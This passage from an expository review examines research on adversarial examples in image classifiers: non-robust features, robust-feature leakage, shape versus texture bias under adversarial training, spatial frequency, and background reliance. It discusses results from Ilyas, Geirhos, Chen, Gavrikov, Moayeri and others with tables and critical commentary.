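His perturbations change a standard network's answer, but a new network trained on them learns almost nothing that helps it classify ordinary photographs. A network can therefore be sensitive to a pattern that isn't a useful feature of the data.

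Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data contain no fragile feature. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its prediction on almost every test image when pixels shifted by 0.01.

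Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept these results but argue that fixing flaws such as overfitting would not eliminate adversarial examples, because some of them exploit useful features. They add that Nakkiran's examples fit a trend in their own data. Of five architectures, those that learned best from the next-class dataset were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. By that trend, other networks should learn nothing from perturbations that don't fool them, as Nakkiran found.

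This reply is sound, but adversarial training penalises every sensitivity an attacker can exploit, whether or not it reflects a useful feature. A gain in robustness alone therefore does not show that a network has given up useful non-robust features.

Engstrom and colleagues also argue that networks can prefer non-robust features, since the new network followed the perturbations more often than the visible objects (43.7% against 16.2%). Nakkiran replicated this result with ℓ2 attacks, but with ℓ∞ attacks the network followed the visible objects more often, so the preference seems to depend on how the perturbations are made. PGD may also make the non-robust features stronger than they are in real photographs, which would favour them in this comparison.

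### Leaked robust features and copied networks

Small perturbations can also carry robust features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. After random relabelling, the feature doesn't predict the new labels. The attack then shifts the feature in each image by 0.1 towards the new label, which makes it slightly predictive, even though a shift of this size can't change the feature's sign.

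Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with a linear classifier restricted to ten robust features. Trained on the random-target images, it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, where guessing gives 10%. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure is for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. Ilyas and colleagues' own control also suggests leakage, since random-target perturbations from a robust network gave 25.2%. On the next-class images, Goh's classifier reached only 6.81%, so he found no leakage there. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed the next-class version to avoid leakage, by making its robust features point to the wrong label.

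Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, raised the problem that the formal definition also admits mixtures of a robust feature and a fragile, useless quantity. If PGD altered only such mixtures in the next-class images, it would flip only the useless part. The new network would then associate the robust part with the wrong class and fail on the test set. Goh also looked for simple non-robust features in CIFAR-10's trucks and frogs. The fragile linear patterns he examined were poor predictors individually, but adding many of them together gave a useful non-robust feature, much as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

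Another objection is that the new network merely learns to copy the old one from its mistakes. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a ResNet-18 briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it mislabelled, without perturbing them, and trained a new network on them with the wrong labels. The new network reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits. A new network trained only on those pictures and labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly.

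Engstrom and colleagues answer that the new network cannot be copying weights, because their results hold across architectures. It must instead be learning the first network's features, as they had claimed. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it labels a horse on grass "frog", and the new network learns the same association. They also note that Nakkiran's examples match the original network's answers just as well, but a new network trained on them does not learn the original's features. Wallace's results still limit what test accuracy can show, because a network can learn from wrongly labelled images through visible properties such as a green background. The evidence that the features are non-robust therefore has to come from the next-class design and its robust-network control.

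### Features that help only classifiers

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful beyond learning to classify from labels. They trained networks on robust and non-robust datasets with three objectives that need no labels. In contrastive learning, the network learns to produce similar activations for differently cropped and recoloured copies of an image. In masked modelling it learns to fill in hidden patches, and in diffusion it learns to remove added noise. They then trained a linear layer on each network's activations, using the same edited images with their labels, and tested it on ordinary photographs.

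Each accuracy here is a percentage of what the same objective achieves with unedited training images. On CIFAR-10, training on the robust dataset gave at least 79% under every objective, while training on the non-robust dataset gave 31% under the worst one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the non-robust dataset gave 64.5% with supervised training but about 14% or less with contrastive learning or diffusion.

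Perturbations made with a contrastive network, starting from noise, showed the same separation in reverse, giving 60.02% accuracy after contrastive training but 18.71% after supervised training. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained with different objectives, but well between supervised networks with different architectures. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training rather than "real" features of the images.

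The measurements support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. Masked modelling and diffusion are scored on how well they restore pixels or predict noise, so a faint pattern contributes little to their loss. Contrastive learning may lose the pattern when it crops and recolours the image. These objectives could miss information in the photographs. The results also don't refute the claim about classifiers, because supervised networks did learn from the non-robust datasets.

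### Replication and reinterpretation since 2025

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* also repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 in 2026 and confirmed that a network can learn from non-robust features alone, even when the robust ones indicate the wrong class.

Other recent work disputes the explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* argues that superposition, the overlap of features inside a network, may be the main cause of adversarial examples, and reports that adversarial training changes it in a ResNet-18 too. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links attacks to this overlap. If so, the weakness can lie in how a network stores its features, even if each feature is robust by itself. This account must also explain why perturbations computed for one network train another to classify unaltered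 photographs. An overlap found only in the first network would not have this effect, so networks trained on the same data would have to overlap their features in similar ways.

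## Tests on altered images: shape, texture and spatial frequency

Researchers can test whether a trained network relies on a feature by removing that feature from the test images and measuring how far the network's accuracy falls. But accuracy can also fall because the altered images look less like the training photographs.

### How cue-conflict images work

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first found that standard networks recognised objects in greyscale photographs almost perfectly, but did much worse than people on silhouettes and worse still on edge drawings. The networks may have needed texture, or they may have failed because they had only processed photographs before. The team therefore built cue-conflict images, which look roughly like photographs but combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. In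 the best-known example, a cat has the skin of an elephant, and a standard ResNet-50 gives "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%.

They made and scored the images in five steps:

1. Collect 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. Collect 48 texture images, three for each category. For animals these show skin or fur, and for many manufactured objects they show the object repeated, such as rows of bottles.
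2. Keep only pictures that four standard networks all classify correctly, so that each network is known to recognise both cues separately.
3. Combine an object photograph with a texture image by style transfer. This algorithm adjusts the pixels until a network's activations match the layout of the first picture and the overall statistics of the second. The full set has 1,280 images.
4. Run a network on each image and convert its 1,000 ImageNet classes into the 16 categories.
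5. Count the answers that match the shape and those that match the texture, and discard the rest. The shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the sum of the two counts.

The shape bias was 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. Ten people saw the same images for a fraction of a second each and were told there was no right or wrong answer. Their shape bias was 95.9%.

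The low scores come from the training data more than from the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. They trained a ResNet-50 on these images, and its shape bias was 81%. Further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs easily reverses this effect. Chen and colleagues tested a version of the network trained this way and found that, of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 79.7% matched the texture.

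### Robust networks on small datasets

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested robust networks by removing one kind of cue at a time. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and Caltech-256, a collection of about 30,000 photographs in 257 categories. For each dataset they trained nine adversarially trained networks, one standard network and one control. The control was an underfitted network trained on clean images, and its accuracy on clean images was close to that of some robust networks. Without this control, a difference between standard and robust networks could be due to the robust networks' lower accuracy.

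Two of the alterations weaken texture. The first is the repainting that Geirhos and colleagues used. The second, called saturation, pushes every pixel value v towards 0 or 1 according to

$$v' = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p}$$

At p = 2 the image stays the same. A slightly bright pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 at p = 8 and 0.998 at p = 1,024, so gentle shading disappears while the borders between light and dark areas remain. The third alteration cuts the image into a grid of patches and shuffles them, which keeps the texture inside each patch but breaks up the object's shape.

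The table gives the results for Caltech-256, where the robust network was trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Except in the first row, each accuracy is computed only on images that the network classified correctly before the alteration.

| Caltech-256 test images | Standard | Underfitted | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.32% | 69.04% | 66.41% |
| Repainted | 16.83% | 9.75% | 19.75% |
| Saturated, p = 1,024 | 20.03% | 23.08% | 51.91% |
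| Shuffled, 2×2 patches | 84.76% | 75.59% | 58.13% |
| Shuffled, 4×4 patches | 51.50% | 33.41% | 20.14% |
| Shuffled, 8×8 patches | 10.84% | 6.03% | 7.70% |

The robust network does much better than the standard network on saturated images and much worse on shuffled ones, as expected if it relies more on shape. On repainted images its advantage is only three points, although it is larger on Tiny ImageNet (18.81% against 7.25%). Shuffling also hurts accuracy more as the perturbation budget used in training grows. With 4×4 patches, accuracy was 35.03% at a budget of 1/255, 30.77% at 2/255, 26.45% at 4/255 and 20.14% at 8/255.

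On Caltech-256 with 4×4 patches, the underfitted control network scores 18 points less than the standard network, and the robust network scores 31 points less. More than half of the robust network's gap therefore also appears in a network that is merely less accurate. On Tiny ImageNet, the underfitted network scores about one point less than the standard network and the robust network scores nine points less, so lower accuracy explains little of the gap. Lower accuracy is easier to rule out as an explanation on saturated images, because the underfitted network does about as badly on them as the standard one on all three datasets.

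### Robust networks on ImageNet

Results on small datasets might not carry over to ImageNet, where a network has to distinguish many similar animals and fur can be the easiest clue to use. Chen and colleagues ran the cue-conflict test on the three pairs of ImageNet networks whose accuracies appeared earlier, all trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3. They excluded 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category, leaving 1,200. Adversarial training raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 22.20% to 70.36%, and the average over the three architectures from about 25% to 67%.

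The score depends somewhat on how it is measured. Chen and colleagues' score for the standard ResNet-50 is within 0.1 points of the original result, but their score for the standard AlexNet is 26.39%, compared with 42.9% in the original paper. They don't discuss the difference. They combined the 1,000 classes by averaging the probabilities within each category, and the difference could come from a different merging rule or different AlexNet weights. Either way, the 39-point rise they measured for AlexNet is between two networks scored by the same rule.

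They then removed cues from ordinary ImageNet photographs. For each pair of networks, they used only validation images that both classified correctly (27,343 for ResNet-50), so each network's accuracy before the changes is 100%. The scrambled row gives the average accuracy over grids of 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8 patches. The black-and-white images have no grey levels, and the silhouettes come from a segmentation network that finds the object's outline. ImageNet-C is a public test set with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression.

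| Test | AlexNet, standard | AlexNet, robust | GoogLeNet, standard | GoogLeNet, robust | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | 26.39% | 65.32% | 25.08% | 65.56% | 22.20% | 70.36% |
| Scrambled patches | 34.59% | 16.92% | 49.74% | 31.15% | 58.04% | 34.46% |
| Repainted | 6.31% | 9.11% | 13.74% | 12.54% | 10.68% | 15.62% |
| Black and white | 20.08% | 35.25% | 43.48% | 44.55% | 16.96% | 53.89% |
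| Silhouettes | 7.72% | 9.30% | 10.17% | 24.12% | 3.95% | 22.30% |
| ImageNet-C | 35.06% | 44.94% | 58.27% | 38.76% | 56.92% | 48.80% |

Scrambling hurts every robust network more than its standard counterpart. On images without texture, the robust networks are not clearly ahead on all three kinds, contrary to the paper's summary. Robust GoogLeNet does slightly worse than the standard version on repainted images (12.54% against 13.74%) and only a percentage point better on black-and-white ones. Robust AlexNet gains less than two points on silhouettes. Even the robust ResNet-50 misclassifies more than three quarters of the silhouettes, although any answer within the correct one of 16 broad categories counts as right.

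The paper also concludes that robust networks do no better than standard ones on ImageNet-C, but robust AlexNet is ten points ahead of standard AlexNet. For ResNet-50, nearly all of the robust network's deficit comes from two corruptions. Its accuracy is 3.72% in fog and 3.40% at low contrast, where the standard network reaches 64.46% and 61.50%. Over the other 13 corruptions, the robust network averages 54.9% and the standard one 56.0%. The robust network does better on images seen through simulated frosted glass (50.93% against 24.92%) and on coarsely pixelated ones (83.83% against 71.14%).

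A strong shape bias does not by itself cause the failure at low contrast. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted images has an even higher shape bias, yet it did better than a standard network on reduced contrast and on every other distortion they tried except blurring.

### Other budgets, norms and architectures

Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, extended the comparison to many more networks. They used the public ImageNet models of Salman and colleagues, with ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5 and ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255, and added XCiT, a family of transformers. They tested each network on 17 sets of altered images that people had also classified. The table shows some results for a ResNet-50 and the smallest transformer. High-pass images keep only fine detail, while low-pass images are blurred.

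| Test images | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, ℓ2 budget 3 | ResNet-50, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | XCiT, standard | XCiT, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 17.42% | 43.98% | 43.05% | 25.55% | 46.80% | 77.55% |
| Silhouettes | 48.12% | 60.62% | 58.75% | 61.88% | 63.75% | 75.31% |
| Edge drawings | 23.75% | 25.62% | 25.62% | 37.50% | 31.87% | 87.12% |
| Sketches | 61.25% | 59.38% | 60.50% | 71.12% | 70.75% | 91.62% |
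| Repainted | 34.38% | 41.75% | 43.25% | 57.75% | 48.75% | 47.12% |
| Reduced contrast | 83.62% | 32.12% | 29.25% | 98.88% | 47.62% | 66.09% |
| High-pass | 33.67% | 26.17% | 30.70% | 69.84% | 36.95% | 46.43% |
| Low-pass | 38.98% | 40.31% | 38.52% | 46.72% | 39.77% | 56.09% |

Gavrikov and colleagues report a cue-conflict score of 43.98% for a robust ResNet-50, while Chen and colleagues report 70.36% for the same architecture and budget. The scores differ because Gavrikov and colleagues divide the shape answers by all images, while Chen and colleagues divide them by the answers that match either cue. In Chen and colleagues' tests, each network gave a matching answer for between 669 and 877 of the 1,200 images. If the robust ResNet-50 did so for 750, a score of 70.36% would mean 528 shape answers, which is 44% of all images. The human scores differ for the same reason. People chose the shape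 in 95.9% of their matching answers but in only 77.55% of all trials, which implies that they chose neither category in about a fifth of trials.

ResNet-50's shape accuracy more than doubles, so the network gives more shape answers, and a loss of texture answers alone cannot explain the rise in shape bias. If the network had only stopped recognising textures, its shape bias would still have risen, because the texture answers would have dropped out of the total, but its shape accuracy would not have changed.

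Gavrikov and colleagues found that shape accuracy on the cue-conflict images rises consistently with the budget under both norms. The two norms give nearly the same score at budgets that reduce clean accuracy by about the same amount. But in the linear model of Tsipras and colleagues, only ℓ∞ training removes faint, widespread patterns. If texture corresponded to those patterns, the two norms should give different scores, so either texture is a different kind of feature or the linear model leaves out something important about images.

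The other rows show that little of the change carries over to other pictures. Adversarial training hardly improves ResNet-50's accuracy on edge drawings, which contain little but an object's contours, and people score more than 60 points higher. Accuracy on sketches falls slightly. On reduced-contrast images, the standard networks score well above people, but the robust networks score well below them, with about half the standard networks' accuracy or less.

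The transformers behave like the convolutional networks in most respects, but adversarial training lowers the smallest transformer's accuracy on repainted images from 57.75% to 48.75%, while it raises that of the convolutional networks. The largest robust transformer has the highest cue-conflict accuracy of all the networks, 48.83%, although it has about 50% more weights than the largest convolutional network in the study.

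Adversarial training also makes the networks' mistakes slightly more like people's. With ℓ2 training, ResNet-50's score rises from 17.9% to 23.9% on a measure of whether a network and a person get the same images wrong. Its average accuracy over all the altered sets changes little (54.5% to 53.0%), while the smallest transformer's falls from 68.9% to 60.6%. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough to make networks classify the way people do.

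### Spatial frequency

Adversarial training contains no instruction about shape or texture, so researchers usually explain the change in terms of spatial frequency. Any image can be written as a sum of waves of brightness. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and form broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves vary within a few pixels and form fine detail.

Gavrikov and colleagues argue that standard networks depend on texture, which is local and consists mostly of middle and high frequencies. An attacker can therefore change these networks' predictions by slightly altering the image in those bands. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to those bands and more dependent on low frequencies, which carry an object's overall layout. A cue-conflict image contains both kinds of information, so the network's prediction shifts from the texture's class to the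 shape's.

Broad areas of light and dark fit the definition of a robust feature better than fine patterns, which usually have much smaller amplitudes in photographs. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 can erase any pattern that raises and lowers pixel values by less than 0.016, and can replace it with the pattern of another class. The same budget barely changes the contrast between a dark animal and a bright sky.

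Direct tests of frequency give mixed support. Zhang and Zhu filtered the Caltech-256 test images and again scored only those that each network had classified correctly before filtering. With only low frequencies left, an ℓ∞-trained network kept 71.1% accuracy, compared with 15.8% for the standard network and 14.5% for the underfitted one. With only high frequencies left, the ℓ∞-trained network kept 3.6%, compared with 16.5% for the standard network and 17.6% for the underfitted one. Lower clean accuracy cannot account for these large differences.

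On ImageNet the effect is much weaker. In Gavrikov and colleagues' results, every robust network does worse than its standard counterpart on high-pass images, as the explanation predicts. But ResNet-50's score on low-pass images barely changes, rising from 38.98% to 40.31% with ℓ2 training and falling to 38.52% with ℓ∞ training, although the paper's text describes a consistent fall. Scoring may explain part of the disagreement with Zhang and Zhu, since Gavrikov and colleagues count all images and average over several strengths of blur. Even so, if adversarial training had shifted most of a network's reliance to low frequencies, its score on low-pass images should rise more than this.

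Chen and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the networks' filters, the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer slides over its input. They measured total variation, which is high when neighbouring weights differ sharply. Its average fell from 110.20 in standard AlexNet to 63.59 in robust AlexNet, and from 36.53 to 22.79 in GoogLeNet, so the robust versions have smoother filters. A smooth filter averages over neighbouring pixels and cancels fine noise. When the team added random noise to photographs, the first layer of robust AlexNet produced almost equally smooth outputs with and without it, while standard AlexNet let the noise through. They link this to an observation they credit to Yin and colleagues (2019), that robust networks can do better than standard ones on images with high-frequency noise.

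After adversarial training, AlexNet had smoother filters, and its accuracy on photographs with Gaussian noise rose from 10.79% to 55.95%. GoogLeNet's filters also became smoother, but its accuracy on the same noise fell from 56.36% to 26.56%. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 45.72% to 33.57%, and the average total variation of its filters rose slightly, from 18.35 to 19.96, although those in its first layer became smoother. Smooth filters may help a network resist noise, but they do not predict which robust networks will resist it.

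Results on low-contrast images are harder to explain by frequency. Gavrikov and colleagues propose that adversarial training mostly adds training images with the same mix of frequencies as ordinary photographs, so the network gets worse at images with a different mix. In their measurements, low-contrast images differ from ordinary ones at the lowest frequencies. But reducing contrast multiplies every wave by the same factor and leaves only the average brightness unchanged, so the proportions of coarse and fine detail stay the same.

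A simpler explanation is that low contrast makes even the pixel differences that mark an object's outline small enough for an attacker to erase, and adversarial training teaches the network to ignore differences of about that size. Suppose an object is brighter than its background by 0.3. At a tenth of the original contrast, the difference is 0.03. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 can darken the object by 0.016 and brighten the background by 0.016, which is enough to erase the boundary. This explanation is inferred from the definition of the budget, not measured, but it would also account for the collapse in fog, which lowers contrast too.

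A network can have a high shape bias without relying on low frequencies. Blurring was the only distortion on which the network trained on repainted images did worse than a standard one, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this network depends on sharp edges. When it and an adversarially trained network give answers that match either the shape or the texture of a cue-conflict image, most of those answers match the shape. But the two networks probably recognise shape from different frequencies, and the cue-conflict score alone would not show this difference.

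### Preference and reliance

A network shown a cue-conflict image has to choose between two cues, and the one it follows need not be the one it depends on when both agree. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that a network may follow a cue in a conflict because the cue is conspicuous, even if it could classify ordinary photographs without it. They dispute the widely held belief that these networks depend heavily on local texture, and they list several other studies that suggest such dependence, including one by Subramanian and colleagues (2023) on spatial frequency and shape bias.

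They also criticise how the images were made. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so an image that combines an airplane's shape with a clock's texture has clock texture everywhere. Convolutional networks combine evidence from all positions, which gives the texture category an advantage unrelated to any preference for texture. The textures also contain colour and pieces of shape. For example, a texture made of small bottles still contains the outlines of bottles. People in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes of the 16 categories, which may have steered them towards shape.

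Burgert and colleagues instead weaken one feature at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 categories, each altered in four ways. Shuffling a 3×3 grid of patches disrupts global shape, the arrangement of the whole object. Shuffling a 6×6 grid also disrupts local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, reduces texture, and converting the image to greyscale removes colour. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

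| Feature weakened | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% |

A ResNet-50 with basic training keeps 80% of its accuracy when the smoothing filter reduces texture, but only 28% when shuffling breaks up local shape. Training the same architecture with stronger regularisation and more varied image augmentation raises the 28% to 62%. CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions, comes closest to people. The pattern for ResNet-50 also holds across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where the model keeps an average of 62% of its accuracy with less texture and 24% with disrupted local shape. Shuffling does more damage than smoothing in 88% of the classes. The exceptions include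 corn, zebra and stone wall, which are easy to recognise from a small patch.

These results depend on the data as well as the network. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on satellite and aerial photographs, where classes such as farmland look like textures, and found that smoothing the images considerably reduced its performance. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour.

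The comparison between texture and shape is less reliable than the paper's title suggests, because the two alterations are not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter leaves about 52% of an image's texture, measured by local variation and high-frequency content, while shuffling 6×6 patches leaves about 18% of its shape, measured by how well the edges match the original. A filter that removed four fifths of the texture might do much more damage, though it would probably also blur the edges. The team acknowledges that its alterations reduce features without eliminating them. The ranking of texture and local shape therefore depends partly on the settings used.

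Part of the dispute is also about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count rows of bottles as texture, while Burgert and colleagues would call the outline of each bottle local shape. The two papers agree that a standard network can classify an object without using its overall arrangement. In the newer experiment, ResNet-50 keeps 83% of its accuracy when global shape is disrupted. In the older paper, a modified ResNet-50 limited to 33×33-pixel patches, with no information about how they fit together, still reached 86.4% top-five accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version.

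### How the objection affects the results for robust networks

Burgert and colleagues did not test any adversarially trained networks, so we can only infer how their results apply to the earlier experiments. Some alterations are stronger than others, which matters when comparing two features in one network but much less when comparing two networks on the same altered images, as Chen and colleagues did.

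The rise in shape bias from 22.20% to 70.36% is therefore still a real difference between the standard and robust ResNet-50, because both processed the same images with the same background texture. Given the objection, though, this difference doesn't support a claim about ordinary photographs. The robust network classifies by shape more often than by texture when the two conflict, but the score doesn't measure how much accuracy it would lose if ordinary photographs had no texture.

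The scrambling test avoids this problem because it removes a cue without adding a conflicting one. It is essentially the same as the patch shuffling test of Burgert and colleagues. The robust networks do worse on it than the standard ones in all three architectures, so they depend more on how the image is arranged across patches.

Two complications affect the size of the gap. Shuffling creates a grid of artificial edges, and Burgert and colleagues measured their effect by drawing the same lines on unshuffled photographs. With an 8×8 grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's score to 0.54, while full shuffling reduced it to 0.07. False edges could confuse a network more if it depends more on strong contours, and Chen and colleagues did not test for this effect. The robust networks also have lower clean accuracy, for which Zhang and Zhu's underfitted network is the only control.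 In that comparison, lower accuracy accounts for much of the gap on Caltech-256 but little of it on Tiny ImageNet.

The tests without texture also avoid forcing shape and texture to conflict, but they support a narrower conclusion than "robust networks rely on shape". Saturated and black-and-white images lack shading, and what remains has maximum contrast. Robust networks perform unusually poorly on low-contrast images, so some of their advantage in these tests could come from the added contrast rather than the missing texture.

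Silhouettes and edge drawings both show an object's outline without its texture, but a silhouette is a large dark area and an edge drawing consists of thin lines. Comparing accuracy on the two therefore helps to distinguish reliance on contours from reliance on large areas. Gavrikov and colleagues found that ℓ2 training raises ResNet-50's accuracy by 12.5 points on silhouettes and 2 points on edge drawings. For a wider version of the network, accuracy rises by 3 points on silhouettes and falls by less than 1 point on edge drawings. The smaller ResNet-18 gains 19 points on silhouettes and 9 on edge drawings. If the robust networks had learned to follow contours as people do, they should have improved on both kinds of picture. The results fit better with a reliance on large areas that stand out strongly from their surroundings. In these tests that area was usually the object, because the silhouettes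 and edge drawings have a plain white background, but in an ordinary photograph it could equally be sky or grass.

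## Tests on altered images: object and background

Images with real backgrounds can show whether a robust network relies on an object or on its surroundings. Moayeri and colleagues, whose linear model predicts that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features, tested this prediction in image networks. They used 20 of Salman and colleagues' public ImageNet models, with a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 for each of five ℓ2 training budgets (0.25 to 5) and five ℓ∞ budgets (0.5/255 to 8/255). They compared each with a standard network of the same depth on five datasets.

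| Dataset | What changes | Source of the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | The background, swapped for another | The network's own class scores |
| Waterbirds | The background, swapped for another | A new linear layer |
| RIVAL10 | Noise on the object or on the background | A new linear layer |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Noise on the core region or on the rest | The network's own class scores |
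| ObjectNet | New photographs, taken in homes | The network's own class scores |

RIVAL10 and Waterbirds have their own classes, so the team froze each network and trained a new linear layer on its last activations. As with a probe, results on these two datasets depend on what the new layer can easily extract from the activations, so they are weaker evidence about which features the network uses for its ImageNet predictions.

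### Swapped backgrounds

*Noise or Signal* (2020) introduced ImageNet-9, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones. Its images show objects cut from their photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the Mixed-Same set, the new background comes from another photograph of the same class, and in the Mixed-Rand set, it comes from a photograph of a random class. The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Pasting leaves odd edges in both sets, so the gap mostly measures how much accuracy a network loses when the background stops matching the class.

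Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks had a larger background gap than their standard baseline, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones did. The ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its Mixed-Same accuracy when the backgrounds were random, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

Waterbirds combines bird photographs with separate pictures of land and water scenes, and the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, compared with half in the test set. Researchers often score this dataset by worst-group accuracy, which *HSFM* (2026) defines as the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. Moayeri and colleagues instead measured the gap in accuracy between matching and mismatched images. All ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger gap than their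 baseline. On both datasets, the gap grew almost steadily with the training budget.

The Waterbirds result could be due more to how the network represents the birds than to how it represents the backgrounds. Telling the two kinds of bird apart may require fine detail, such as the shape of the bill or feet. If adversarial training removes some of that detail from the activations, the new linear layer has less information about the bird and will put more weight on the scene, even if the network represents scenes no better than before. The same thing happens in the linear model.

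The team found similar results for five other architectures trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3. A double-width ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 budget of 5 had a background gap 50% larger than its baseline's. But ℓ∞ training sometimes gave the same network a smaller gap than the baseline's. The linear model can't explain a smaller gap, because its reliance on the spurious feature is already zero after standard training.

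### Lower accuracy as an explanation

Robust networks have lower clean accuracy, which makes accuracy drops harder to compare. Moayeri and colleagues point out that a less accurate network has less accuracy to lose, so its absolute gap may understate its reliance on backgrounds. They therefore also report the gap as a percentage of Mixed-Same accuracy.

However, low accuracy can also make the gap larger, even as a percentage. *Noise or Signal* tested five standard networks trained on ImageNet. The least accurate scored 69.7% on Mixed-Same and had a gap of 13.6 points, a relative drop of 19.5%. The most accurate scored 85.4% and had a gap of 7.8 points, a relative drop of 9.1%. A standard network can therefore have as large a relative drop as the robust ResNet-50 trained at budget 5. A network may rely more on the background simply because it recognises objects poorly.

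An underfitted control network, like the one Zhang and Zhu used, would help separate the two effects. Some of the networks Moayeri and colleagues tested could serve as a rough substitute. For example, the standard ResNet-18 and the ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 budget of 1 have similar clean accuracy (69.79% and 70.43%), but the paper compares each robust network only with the baseline of the same depth.

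The difference between the norms is better evidence that lower accuracy doesn't fully explain the larger background gap. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets form pairs with similar clean accuracy. For example, ResNet-50 reaches 62.83% at an ℓ2 budget of 3 and 63.86% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. If low accuracy alone enlarged the gap, it should have done so about equally under both norms, but the gap grew in nearly all the ℓ2-trained networks and only half of the ℓ∞-trained ones.

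*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that accuracy is a poor measure of background reliance because it also reflects confusion between similar classes. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) still uses ImageNet-9, but compares the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand versions of the same object, with its pixels, position and size unchanged. Only the background differs within each pair, so the comparison can show which images are affected by the change, unlike a difference between two average accuracies.

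### Noise on the object or on the background

Another way to measure reliance on a region is to add random noise to it and see how far accuracy falls. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, did this with RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with the outline of every object marked by hand. They added Gaussian noise at seven strengths, either inside the outline or outside it. Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) compares the two accuracies:

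$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{\text{bg}}-a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\;1-\bar a)},\qquad \bar a=\frac{a_{\text{bg}}+a_{\text{fg}}}{2}$$

Here a_bg is the accuracy with noise on the background and a_fg the accuracy with noise on the object. The score is positive if noise on the object lowers accuracy more. The denominator is the largest gap possible for two accuracies with that average. Suppose one network scores 80% with a noisy background and 40% with a noisy object, while another scores 95% and 75%. The second has half the gap, but its RFS is higher (0.67 against 0.50) because two accuracies that average 85% cannot differ by more than 30 points.

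Robust ResNets had a lower RFS than every other group tested, including transformers and networks trained without labels. Networks trained at ℓ2 budgets of 1 and 3 had similar scores. In the later study, which covered five budgets per norm, RFS fell as the ℓ2 budget rose, and ℓ∞ training lowered it too. RFS also depends on the class. For pictures of ships, noise on the background often does more damage than noise on the ship, whichever network is tested.

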